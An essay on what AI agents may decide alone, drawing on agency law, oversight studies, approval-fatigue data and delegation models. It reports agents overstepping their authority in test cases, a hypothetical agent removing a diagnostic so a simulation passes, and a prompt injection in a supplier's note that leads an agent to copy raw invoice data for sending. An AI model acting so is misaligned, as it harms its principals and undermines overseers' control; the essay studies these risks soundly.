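# What AI agents may decide on their own, and what needs a human decision

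## What it means to give an AI agent authority

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) describes an AI agent as software that perceives the world, reasons, and acts autonomously to carry out a user's instructions. Most current agents consist of a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) connected to tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment card. The agent repeatedly gathers information, acts and observes the result. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this loop as the difference between an agent and a fixed workflow. For example, a chatbot asked about the school holidays might suggest a day camp and a trip to the zoo, while an agent could also book them.

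When an AI agent makes a booking, it commits the person or organization it acts for, called its principal. Authority is the right to make a decision or commitment for the principal, and only the principal can grant it. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci and Lu for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which writes technical standards for digital identity, states that no automated system generates authority of its own.

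Suppose a town council's software contract, worth about 50,000 a year, is coming up for renewal, and an officer hands the job to an AI agent. The agent collects bids, shortlists suppliers and sets a deadline for their replies. It also has access to the council's electronic signature account, so it can technically sign the new contract, but nobody has told it whether to do so.

### Ability, permission, authority, approval, accountability

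Ability is what the software can do, and technical permission is what the surrounding system lets it do. An agent may be able to write the command that empties a folder, but if its account can only read files, the command fails. Engineers often treat the two as one. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), for instance, counts an agent's model, tools and credentials as part of what it is capable of. The distinction is useful because different people change each one. A developer raises ability by swapping in a better model, while an administrator widens permission by ticking a box, possibly without thinking about the council's contracts.

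An agent that is able to delete files does not necessarily have the authority to delete them. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of test scenarios about when agents should check with their users, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to tidy away the generated files among their downloads. The agent can reasonably put an automatically made thumbnail in the trash, since the user then has 30 days to get it back. Deleting the thumbnail permanently is a different matter, even though the user's instruction is the same and the computer allows both. Professional norms and the prospect of having to answer for their actions are much of what keeps people from treating access as authority. Bucci and Lu argue that designers have to build this distinction into software through access controls and checks, and that without them the system acts up to the limit of what it can do.

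An agent can do a job well and still lack the authority to do it. If the council's agent signs with the best supplier at the best price, it has still signed without authority. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) treats an act outside the assigned scope as a harm to the delegation relationship, even when it causes no other harm. The paper introduces AuthorizationBench, a test built from 44 real cases of agents overstepping. According to Pochampally's summary of the paper, agents on four models acted beyond their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. Because the tasks were based on known oversteps, these figures are a poor guide to how often agents overstep in ordinary use, but they do suggest that current models can't simply be relied on to notice the limits of their authority.

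Approval is a person's agreement to a particular act. Someone can have authority without needing approval each time. An office manager with a standing instruction to buy paper, for example, does not ask every month. Someone can also give approval without having the authority to do so, as when an intern at the council clicks "approve" on the contract because the button appeared on the intern's screen. Giving an agent information is also different from approving what it does. Pochampally distinguishes "Which of the two final_report.pdf files do you mean?", a request for a fact, from "May I permanently delete this file?", a request for permission. A council clerk who answers an agent's question about a bidder's current email address has not approved any act.

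Accountability concerns who must answer for the result, and it can fall on a party that never authorized the act. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a customer about a discount that the airline did not offer. The airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, but the tribunal rejected the argument, as Desai and Riedl recount. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out that delegation assigns authority and responsibility, and therefore accountability for outcomes, as well as dividing a task into pieces. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) argues that an organization should give an agent only as much freedom as the organization is prepared to answer for. That seems right as an upper limit, but it leaves open who inside the organization may accept the risk,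 which is a fairly large question for a council.

### Actual and apparent authority

Agency law is the long-established body of law on people acting for other people. The standard American summary is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), which courts often follow although it is not a statute. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out much the same scheme for common-law systems generally.

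An agent has actual authority when, at the time it acts, it reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants it to act that way. This authority is express when the principal asked for the act, and implied when the act is necessary or incidental to what the principal asked for. In Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), for example, a driver who must take a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf even though nobody mentioned petrol.

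Implied authority can extend further than a principal might like. Desai and Riedl imagine an employer who hands an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m. and gets on the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The document must arrive 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant chooses a $150 courier over alternatives at $100 and $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to choose it, given the urgency and the lack of direction.

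Authority to sign a contract also does not necessarily cover every term in it. Open Casebook gives the example of Paul, who hires Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books, which plainly lets Adam sign a purchase agreement. The seller slips in a clause that sends Paul's unrelated claims about school bullying to arbitration, so that Paul would lose his right to a trial. Adam has no authority to agree to that clause. An American court reached the same result for a tax and estate-planning attorney who signed an arbitration agreement inside a hospital admission form. So even if the council's officer had explicitly told the agent to sign the renewal, the agent would not necessarily have had authority to accept all of the supplier's terms.

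Apparent authority depends on what an outsider reasonably believes. If a supplier reasonably believes that the agent may commit the council, and that belief comes from something the council said or did, the council can be bound by a contract it never authorized. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, states that apparent agency can never arise solely from the acts of the supposed agent. An email in which the council's agent announces that it has power to sign would therefore not be enough. The council is in a weaker position if it gives the agent official letterhead and the title "Head of Procurement". Thoughtworks, a consultancy that sells a governance framework for agents, similarly observes that calling an agent "VP of Procurement" instead of "Junior Clerk" changes what outsiders may reasonably assume, even when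 the software and its limits are identical.

Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. Under the American Law Institute's rules, it lasts until the outsider can no longer reasonably believe the agent has authority, even if the principal has withdrawn it. If the officer privately tells the agent to stop negotiating, a supplier who has dealt with it for weeks may still be entitled to rely on what it says. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) concludes that the principal is responsible for managing how the agent's authority appears to outsiders and bears the risk of getting this wrong.

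### Where the comparison with a human agent fails

All of this assumes that the agent is a person. Legal agency begins when the principal asks and the agent agrees, and software can't agree to anything. Kleinberger (2011) states in a textbook on agency that a computer program cannot legally be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. Wu's *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* quotes a comment in the Restatement that describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Strictly, then, the council's agent is closer to a tool than to an employee.

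A recent American ruling points the same way on a narrower question. In August 2026, Wu reports, a federal appeals court lifted an order that had kept the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping assistant on Amazon. The judges held that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. The case concerned a computer-trespass statute and an assistant running in the user's own browser. The court did not rule on other designs or decide what an assistant may sign.

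The missing duties probably matter more in practice than the missing consent. A human agent owes the principal loyalty and must stay within actual authority, and one who strays can lose pay, become liable for the deal or have to pay damages. Desai and Riedl point out that these rules discipline people because people fear the penalties, which a program does not. Suing an AI agent would also achieve little, because it cannot pay fines or appear in court, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes. An AI agent also has several companies behind it, rather than being a single party who owes the principal loyalty. *AI Agents are not ready* separates the firm that trained the model, the firm that hosts it and the firm that built the agent around it, each of which shapes what the agent does. A council officer who thinks of the agent as a loyal junior colleague is therefore relying on a duty of loyalty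 that nobody has taken on.

Parts of agency law are still useful for thinking about AI agents. Desai and Riedl use it as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, rather than as rules to impose on software, which seems sensible. Actual authority can't rest on a program's "beliefs" in the way it rests on an employee's. But the legal test already relies partly on how a reasonable person in the agent's position would interpret the principal's words, and one can apply that standard to an AI agent's action without assuming that the agent has beliefs. Apparent authority is even easier to apply because it depends on the belief of a third party, such as a supplier. How courts will apply these doctrines is unsettled, as *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) acknowledges.

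### What the principal wants, and how little of it the instruction contains

Governance intent is what the people entitled to decide have decided they want, including their goals, how they rank them, the risk they will accept and the exceptions they would make. An instruction usually includes only a small part of it. Suppose the officer typed "renew the software contract, best value". That leaves out whether a cheap supplier with a poor security record is acceptable, and whether the council would pay more to spare its staff a new system. The answers might be in the minutes of a meeting, or known only to the finance director. If the council never considered a question, the agent can't find the answer by reading more carefully, and somebody has to decide it.

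Writing a longer instruction helps only up to a point. Desai and Riedl give the example of a self-driving car told to take the most efficient route. Its owner may care about time, distance, tolls or fuel, and how much each matters may change from day to day. Turning an instruction into software settings loses more of what was meant. A credential, the digital token that lets a system act, may state that an agent can perform a class of actions but omit the purposes and conditions the grantor had in mind. Bucci and Lu observe that a system can then stay technically within its authorization but depart from what the principal meant.

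People don't read instructions alike either. Pochampally had three computer-science students label 156 scenarios by whether an agent should go ahead, ask or refuse, and all three agreed on only 79. In one scenario, the user says "Move Project Sync to 3 PM". In the paired scenario, the user only wants to hear about calendar conflicts, but the proposed action is the same edit. Across twelve such pairs, 80.6% of votes favoured going ahead when the user had requested the action, and 52.8% still did when the user hadn't. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of real incidents, includes a very similar category, in which agents turned a request for information into an action with consequences. Three students are a small sample, but if they disagreed about a calendar entry, a council's officers and councillors probably wouldn't all agree about a contract.

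### Levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay by Feng and others for the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposes five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares planning and work with the agent. A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs sign-off on a consequential step. An observer can watch the activity log and press an emergency stop. The levels are a design choice separate from ability, so a very capable agent can still run at a low one. They describe how much a user takes part, but not whether that user is entitled to decide. The essay defines the user as whoever issues the initial request, which may be another AI agent. An agent built for an approver would therefore work as designed if the council's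 intern, or another piece of software, signed off the contract. The agent might also settle the outcome through a shortlist that nobody examines, and its autonomy level would not show this.

There are four views on what should decide whether the council's agent may sign the contract. The first reserves certain decisions for people, so the agent may prepare the whole contract, but only a person with the right to commit the council may sign it. The second grants authority in advance through written rules that set a delegation envelope, the set of actions the agent may take without asking. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) similarly describes institutions approving rules instead of every individual act. The third holds that developers should train agents to judge the limits of their own authority, so that the agent goes ahead when the council's wishes are clear enough and otherwise asks. The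 fourth lets the agent act first and account for it afterwards, with a full record that lets the council ratify the signature, meaning approve it after the fact, or try to undo it.

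## The view that some decisions must stay with people

People who want a person to sign the council's contract care about who is entitled to choose the supplier and who answers for that choice afterwards. They would want the procurement officer or the councillors to choose even if an agent picked the better supplier more often than the officer did.

### Choosing among values, and answering for the choice

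Suppose the agent has two bids. One supplier lost customers' data last year, and the other has a clean record but costs 8,000 more a year. The agent can estimate how likely another breach is and what it would cost. But it can't learn from the bids how much the council should pay to protect residents' data, because that depends on how the council ranks security against other uses of the money. If nobody at the council gives the agent that ranking and it picks a supplier anyway, it is using a ranking that came from the model's training or from chance.

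Becoming more capable doesn't give an agent the right to set the ranking. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme for supply chains in which the human still owns the goal at the highest level of autonomy, even when the agent interprets that goal and plans all the work.

The argument is stronger for a council than for a private person. A person can let a shopping agent choose any kettle because the choice is their own. But councillors hold their powers on behalf of residents, and common-law courts generally don't let officials delegate a discretion that a legislature gave them unless the legislature allowed it.

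A separate argument is that software can't be held accountable as a person can. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, imagines an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could get the run to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or removing the diagnostic that shows something is wrong. A scientist who knowingly did this would risk their career, but the prospect of a penalty doesn't restrain software, as Desai and Riedl also point out. Engineers can retrain the agent or switch it off afterwards, but that repairs a component and puts no personal pressure on the agent when it chooses an action. The people and institutions around the agent bear the consequences.

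DeBardeleben partly agrees with the objection that nobody holds an autopilot to account either, and that making the deploying organization liable is enough. Liability gives the organization a reason to be careful, but it affects what the agent does only if the organization puts a safeguard in place beforehand, such as a narrow permission or a second reviewer. DeBardeleben also thinks that making agents care about their own future could backfire, since a system that wants to keep its authority has a reason to hide its defects.

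As a remedy, DeBardeleben proposes that the process that suggests an action should not be its only approver and auditor. For sensitive actions, the second approver may be a person or an independent system. So although the asymmetry shows that people will have to answer for the council's contract, it doesn't by itself show that a person must approve it. That conclusion also depends on the belief that nobody should answer for a commitment they had no chance to refuse. This belief is fairly easy to accept for a contract worth 50,000 a year and much harder to accept for a box of printer paper.

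*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), a philosophical paper that grew out of the debate over autonomous weapons, sets two conditions for human control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Tracking would fail if the council came to care more about security and the agent went on ranking bids by price. The second, tracing, requires that any outcome be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and appreciates that others may rightly hold them responsible. An intern who clicked "approve" without knowing what the agent had drafted would not satisfy this condition. Approval just before an act therefore does not guarantee control in this sense, and because neither condition requires such approval,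 control may exist without it.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues make the broadest claim in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. They consider values such as accuracy, privacy and safety in turn, and conclude that the risks to people grow as users cede control and that ceding all of it has no clear benefit. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported over 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing warning systems. The paper reviews products and literature but does not measure risk, and it also lists benefits that grow with autonomy, such as more help with less guidance. It makes a good case that people should keep the ability to say no, but it is not specific enough to show which decisions the council's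 officer has to keep.

### What the law already reserves

Governments faced a similar question when they began to hire contractors. Under the US Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998, a function is "inherently governmental" if it is so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. The definition includes value judgments in decisions for the government, including judgments about money. It normally excludes gathering information and giving advice. In a 2011 policy letter, the Office of Federal Procurement Policy reserved awarding contracts and approving contractual documents for federal employees. It allowed contractors to develop options if an official can override them, but warned that their work can come so close to a finished decision that it pre-empts the official's. These rules weren't meant for a town council's software, but they divide the work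 much as the reserved-decision view would.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Only individuals have this right, so it could help a resident if an agent stops their housing benefit, but not a software company if an agent rejects its bid.

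An organization might try to avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who just clicks to approve them. Guidelines from the European data protection authorities try to prevent this by requiring meaningful oversight from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency that supplied scores but left the loan decisions to lenders. The court held that producing a score was already an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it.

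Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include many systems for hiring, credit and public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules generally don't require a person to make the decision. Article 14 comes closest to requiring this for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

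These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A tool for choosing between software suppliers would probably not count as high-risk anyway.

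In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Australia's Full Federal Court held by two to one that nobody at the tax office had decided to waive the interest on a taxpayer's debt. In December 2014 Pintarich had received a letter from the office that appeared to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000 for the debt, interest included. He paid, and the office later told him that he still owed interest. An officer had typed details into a template, and a computer had generated and issued the letter without the officer checking it. The majority said a decision required a mental process of reaching a conclusion as well as an outward sign of it. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that automation had changed how agencies make decisions and that the legal idea of a decision had to change with it.

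The case suggests that reserving a decision for a person protects outsiders only if that person actually decides before the letter goes out. The majority's reasoning seems to support the reserved-decision view, because it makes a human mind part of any decision, but the man who relied on the letter bore the loss, and the agency was not bound by its computer's output. The case concerned a statutory power over tax, and a supplier who relied on apparent authority might have a stronger claim against the council.

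### A test for reserving a decision

The arguments and the legal rules pick out fairly similar acts, and one can combine them into a test. An agent should leave a decision to a person entitled to make it if the decision does any of the following:

- It sets or changes a goal. Paying 8,000 more for security is a choice of this kind, and American law would call it a value judgment.
- It grants an exception. Suppose the council requires a security certificate and the best bidder's has lapsed. Waiving the requirement changes the council's rule for one case, so it belongs to whoever may change the rule. The loosened tolerance in DeBardeleben's simulation is also an exception, although it looks like a technical setting.
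- It binds the principal. This covers signing the contract, and also accepting a new arbitration clause inside it.
- It affects outsiders' rights. Stopping a resident's benefit is the clearest case, and disqualifying a bidder may be another.
- It cannot be undone, as when an agent permanently deletes a file or publishes a confidential bid.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a similar checkpoint when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside ordinary scope. Ambiguity is not on the list above because an agent can often resolve it by asking for a fact, such as which of two files the user meant. The paper also suggests that agents prefer drafts, dry runs and recycle bins, which would take many acts off the list.

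Read literally, the test would require a human decision for far too many actions, including buying a bus ticket, which binds the principal, and sending an email, which can't be undone. The principal therefore has to say how large a commitment or loss must be before the test applies. The American policy letter does something similar when it lets agencies authorize contractors to buy supplies within specified price ranges. A person still makes the decision in such a case, but only once and in general terms.

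The test can also fail if someone applies it to one step at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's condition. Whoever applies the test therefore has to consider what the whole sequence of steps would do.

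### Whether approval becomes a rubber stamp

This view assumes that the person who approves a decision really makes it, but considerable evidence suggests that people often don't. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that relied on human oversight and concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies expect. The policies may even do harm, because the promise of a human overseer makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty algorithm. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The review predates current AI agents, and much of the research behind it concerns people who receive a single prediction or score, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending.

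In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), two of the people who argued against full autonomy in 2025 concede that current oversight of agents works badly. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe users who have to pursue their own task, follow a fast stream of agent activity and judge each permission request, all at once. They connect this with the "irony of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the system fails. They still want human oversight, but they want developers to take the overseer's attention and skill as seriously as the agent's capability.

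According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the developers Perplexity and Anthropic both name approval fatigue, in which users get used to approval prompts and stop reading them, as a core vulnerability. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

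A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users aren't paying attention. If 5 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a careful user might refuse all 5, plus 25 harmless ones they would rather handle differently. A careless user might approve all 5 and refuse 30 harmless ones after misreading them. Both would have accepted 97% of the requests. When dangerous requests are rare, the acceptance rate depends almost entirely on what people do with the safe ones, and Anthropic thinks most of its prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They might read plans more carefully, but a plan also contains more to disagree with.

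To measure how much attention people pay to permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt partway through each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while the automated check that Anthropic now uses in place of most prompts blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

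These numbers are much stronger evidence of rubber-stamping than the 97%, but they have limitations. Anthropic published them to justify a change to its own product. The testers worked in a study environment where a bad command could not hurt anything they owned, and they knew they were being evaluated. Fatigue can't fully explain the results, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Many may never have been able to judge the commands, or may have assumed that nothing in the study could be dangerous.

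Some users stop answering permission prompts altogether. In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Even attentive reviewers can miss defects. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, while their success at finding defects varied a lot. An organization therefore can't use reviewers' confidence to judge whether oversight works.

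### Fewer approvals, with better evidence

People who think some decisions must stay with humans can accept most of this and reply that it is a reason not to ask people to approve everything. They would have agents ask for approval less often and do so before a consequential step. The person would see the relevant evidence and be free to refuse. The findings support some parts of this reply better than others.

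The evidence for asking less often is mostly indirect. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study fits the idea that each extra prompt uses up some attention. But the study compares earlier and later points in sessions, and testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

There is better support for involving people before the agent acts. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants supervise computer-use agents in a live web environment. They compared four strategies that differed in how the user and the agent divided the work and how closely the user stayed involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but participants' ability to stop those actions once they were visible did not improve as much. The qualitative results suggest that people stepped in when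 they could recognize that a risky moment called for judgment, and that having the right controls was not enough.

Some developers already work this way. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they set limits beforehand and planned jointly with the agent, as well as monitoring and reviewing its work. But approving a plan can't replace approving the act, because the agent may not follow the plan. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers tend to treat the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent will do. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, by contrast asks the user to confirm before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks entirely, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus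 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

Hossain and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on what to show the approver. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and assigned 20 people to each of four approval screens. The fourth screen contained the same facts as the full log but stated the combined effect in one sentence, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. It did not label the request a violation.

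| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts with a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

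Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Reorganizing that information reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this gain is uncertain, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. For violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps, the log and the consequence statement did equally badly, and people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each. People who see an unsafe request half the time may also be more suspicious than people who see one a month.

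Better evidence takes time to read, which is a further reason to ask less often. At the median times in the study, a reviewer would need about 27 minutes to handle 100 bare prompts and about 55 minutes for 100 prompts with a consequence statement. Reviewers can more easily find time for the longer prompts when they have ten requests than when they have several hundred.

The power to refuse has the least experimental support, because participants in studies like this one are free to refuse and many approve unsafe requests anyway. The case for it rests more on definition, since someone who can't say no isn't deciding anything. According to a Social Science Research Council primer that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, users can intervene meaningfully only when they know, see and control enough to act before a small error grows. A council officer who receives the contract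 an hour before the old one expires, with no other supplier still available, has little choice but to approve it, even with a "refuse" button.

The council might need only two approvals for the renewal. An authorised officer would approve the criteria before the agent invites bids. Later, someone with authority to commit the council would review the final contract, its changes from the old one and the bids the agent rejected, with enough time to send the contract back. This is practical for one contract a year. A company whose agents place thousands of small orders a day can't review each one this closely, and if it tries, its reviewers will probably end up approving orders without reading them.

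## The view that written rules can grant authority in advance

A company that can't review every order its agents place can still decide once which kinds of orders it will allow. Councils already do this when they set spending limits for their staff.

People who hold this view can agree that a person must decide, but they want that person to decide earlier, about a whole class of acts, with time to think and consult colleagues. Writing a rule also makes it easier to involve the right person. The council can require its finance director to sign off a rule about contracts, whereas an approval prompt goes to whoever is at the screen.

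South (2025) makes a practical case for granting authority in advance in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in online. One user could soon have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day, too many to approve one by one. South suggests that an administrator instead limit an agent's budget, the data it can reach and how fast it can call other services, and that software enforce these limits. South also acknowledges that this conflicts with least privilege, the security principle that a program should have no more access than its task needs. If nobody knows in advance what a flexible agent will need, the administrator has to either grant too much access or accept interruptions.

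### The delegation envelope

Armesto and Kolb describe such a boundary in detail in *Toward a Science of Intent*. Before acting on a request, the system turns it into four sets of conditions:

- Meaning: what the person is asking for, and what would count as success.
- Evidence: which sources the agent may rely on, and how recent they must be.
- Method: which tools and steps the agent may use, and how it can undo them.
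- Institutional authority: who may approve the act, and up to what limit.

An action is inside the delegation envelope only if it meets all four conditions. The agent takes actions that are inside the envelope, asks about those at the boundary, and either escalates those outside it to someone who can decide or does nothing.

Their main example is the request "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting." For meaning, the agent must identify the traveller, the booking and the new meeting time, and find a flight that arrives before the meeting starts. For evidence, it may use the current travel policy, the booking record and airline data less than 15 minutes old. For method, it retrieves the booking, checks the policy, compares fares and places a temporary hold on a seat, which it must release if nobody approves the trip. For authority, it may act alone only if the trip is domestic,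 the cabin stays the same and the new fare is at most 200 higher than the old one. International travel, a visa problem or a larger increase goes to a person. Even within these limits, the agent may only hold the fare and draft a notification, and it needs approval to buy the ticket.

The example also shows how easily a written rule can depart from what its writers meant. Armesto and Kolb say in their prose that the agent should ask about an increase close to the cap. But their sample code lets the agent act on any increase up to 200 and has it escalate anything larger, with no range in between where it asks. An agent following the code would hold a fare that was 195 higher, while one following the prose would probably check first.

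Software often can't be certain that a condition holds, for example when it may have taken the new meeting time from a badly written email. Armesto and Kolb therefore give a second version of the envelope, in which the agent may act only if the probability that all four conditions hold reaches a threshold, and more severe actions have higher thresholds. If the agent is 95% sure of each condition and the four uncertainties are independent, it is only about 81% sure of all four (0.95 to the fourth power). That may be enough to hold a seat, but not to buy a non-refundable ticket if the threshold for buying is 99%. To reach 99%, the agent would have to be about 99.75% sure of each condition. If the agent estimates these probabilities itself, an overconfident agent gets a wider envelope than its principal intended.

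Steps that are each allowed can be forbidden in combination, as with the invoice file in Hossain and colleagues' example. An institution may let clerks draft payment instructions and approve payments, but forbid the same clerk from doing both for one payment, because the approval is meant to catch mistakes and fraud in the draft. Similarly, an agent allowed to make any purchase under 200 can spend 5,700 in thirty purchases of 190 without breaking the rule. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a condition on the whole sequence, which can cover the order of steps, separation of duties, accumulated risk and whether the agent can still undo earlier steps. The condition can also permit a step the agent could not otherwise take, for example when a supervisor approves the complete workflow containing it.

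The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. Armesto and Kolb are executives at Taller Technologies and use its products as illustrations. They propose a test that would compare how often an agent takes unauthorized actions when it is given the four sets of conditions and when the same model is given extra time to think instead. Without results from such a test, the envelope is a useful way to write down a boundary, but there's little reason yet to believe that agents will stay inside it. Armesto and Kolb also point out that "authorized" here only means authorized under an explicit policy, and a harmful policy can authorize harmful acts.

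### How wide the boundary should be

Armesto and Kolb don't explain how an organization should choose a number like 200. Economists have a standard model for this problem, which goes back to Bengt Holmström's work in the 1970s. In the model, a principal hands a decision to an agent who knows more about the situation but is biased. The principal can't pay or penalize the agent according to the result, and can only choose which decisions to permit. Alonso and Matouschek's *Optimal delegation* (2008) analyses a general version. The lack of payments makes the model fit software fairly well, since a fine wouldn't change how a program behaves.

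In the simplest version, suppose the council's agent decides how much to spend on each repair, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for 1,000. The agent knows the right amount, called the state. The council knows only that every amount on the scale is equally likely to be the right one. The council's loss is the square of the gap between what the agent spends and the right amount, so large mistakes count disproportionately more than small ones. The agent prefers to spend the right amount plus a constant bias b. With b = 0.2, it wants to spend 200 too much on every repair.

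If the council gives the agent full freedom, the agent overspends by 0.2 each time and the expected loss is 0.2 squared, or 0.040. If the council instead fixes spending at the best single amount, 0.5, the expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. The biased agent does better than the fixed amount because it has information about which repairs are expensive.

The council can do better still with a cap, c. The agent then spends its preferred amount whenever that is below c, and otherwise spends c. When the state is below c − b, the cap doesn't bind and the loss is b². When the state is higher, the loss is the squared gap between c and the state. Averaging over all states gives:

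Expected loss = b²(c − b) + [(1 − c)³ + b³] / 3

As the cap c rises, this loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)². The rate is negative below c = 1 − b and positive above it, so the loss is lowest at that point, where it equals b² − (4/3)b³. With b = 0.2, the best cap is 0.8, or 800, and the expected loss is about 0.029.

One can check this result without calculus. The cap of 0.8 limits the agent's spending when the right amount is above 0.6. The right amount averages 0.8 in those cases, so 0.8 is the best single sum to spend in each of them.

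| Agent's bias (b) | Best cap | Expected loss with that cap | Expected loss with full freedom | Expected loss with no freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.160 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.5, the agent always spends up to the cap, so the council gains nothing from the agent's knowledge. With any larger bias, the council should set a fixed amount.

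This derivation finds the best cap but doesn't prove that a cap beats every other kind of rule. Bengt Holmström proved that it does in this simple setting. Melumad and Shibano (1991) showed that a cap isn't always best when the agent's bias changes a lot with the circumstances. The best rule may then offer the agent just two options. For the general model, Alonso and Matouschek found that permitting a single continuous range is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

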